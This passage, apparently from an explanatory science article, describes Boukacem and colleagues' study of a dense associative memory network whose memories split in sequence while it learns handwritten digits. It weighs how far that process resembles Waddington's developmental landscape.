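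Their network recognises handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. It has 100 hidden units called memories, each with 784 weights that one can view as a picture and ten labels, one for each digit. The network computes the overlap between the image and each memory, divides it by a fixed temperature, raises it to the power n if it is positive, and adds up the results, weighted by the labels. A higher n makes the network more selective. A memory with 80 percent of the best overlap contributes about half as much as the best one if n is 3, but only 0.1 percent as much if n is 30.

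Training adjusts the memories and labels together, 79,400 weights in all. In weight space, the network would be one ball in 79,400 dimensions. Boukacem and colleagues instead plot 100 balls, one for each memory, in the 784-dimensional space of pictures. Swapping two memories along with their labels moves the network to another point in weight space but leaves this set of balls unchanged, so the plot removes the permutation symmetry, though it still shows weights rather than functions.

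With n = 3, the memories spread out towards most digits at about the same time, whereas with n = 30 they moved together and split in sequence. In one run on 200 images, every memory soon looked like a 1. By epoch 900 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), they had all become a mixture of 1 and 9. One group then returned to a 1, and the other became a mixture of 4, 7 and 9 before splitting again. The memories that became 3s and 5s were identical until epoch 1,800. The order varied somewhat between runs, but 1, 4 and 9 usually came first and 0 and 2 last.

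While the memories are identical, a network with a single memory and larger labels could compute the same function. Each split gives the network another distinct memory, so it passes through highly redundant settings before reaching its final one.

The branching tree in their main figure was drawn with UMAP, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. They acknowledge that UMAP is unreliable for quantitative analysis, so they also described each memory as a weighted sum of the training images. In a network trained only on 1s, 4s and 7s, the weights in these sums showed the same two splits, first between 1 and the other digits, then between 4 and 7.

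### How close it comes to Waddington

To analyse a single split, Boukacem and colleagues reduced the network to two memories and two digits. Before the split, the memories are identical, and two numbers describe them: α, the share of the first digit in the picture, and ℓ, the label. For the digits 1 and 4, there are two stable points at n = 20, each close to one of the digits. Near n = 30 there is only one, an even mixture with α near ½ and ℓ near 0, and at higher n there are two again. These points are stable only while the memories stay identical. If the memories can differ, the points are saddles, and the memories move apart.

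In a network with 100 memories, the number of saddles also affected whether the final mix of memories depended on where they started. With two saddles, memories started near a 1 became mostly 1s, and memories started near a 7 became mostly 7s. With one, the final mix was balanced from either start. So the path affected the memories, but networks with different numbers of 1s and 7s could still classify every image the same way.

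At higher temperatures, the network stopped learning digits in roughly the reverse of the order it normally learned them, until only 1 was left. Boukacem and colleagues compare this to stem cells that biologists keep in an intermediate state by constantly supplying signals.

They describe their study of small networks as an attempt to make the analogy "a rigorous equivalence", but they establish only a strong resemblance. The two-number description covers just the approach to one split, and they need more dimensions afterwards. They also acknowledge that the landscape for a single memory changes as the other memories move. They compare this to the ropes under Waddington's surface and suggest that the labels might act as the ropes.

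Cells also influence one another, so a changing landscape doesn't rule out the comparison. A bigger difference is that the labels change throughout training along with the memories, while a genome is nearly fixed. Only the network's architecture, its training images, n and the temperature stay fixed.
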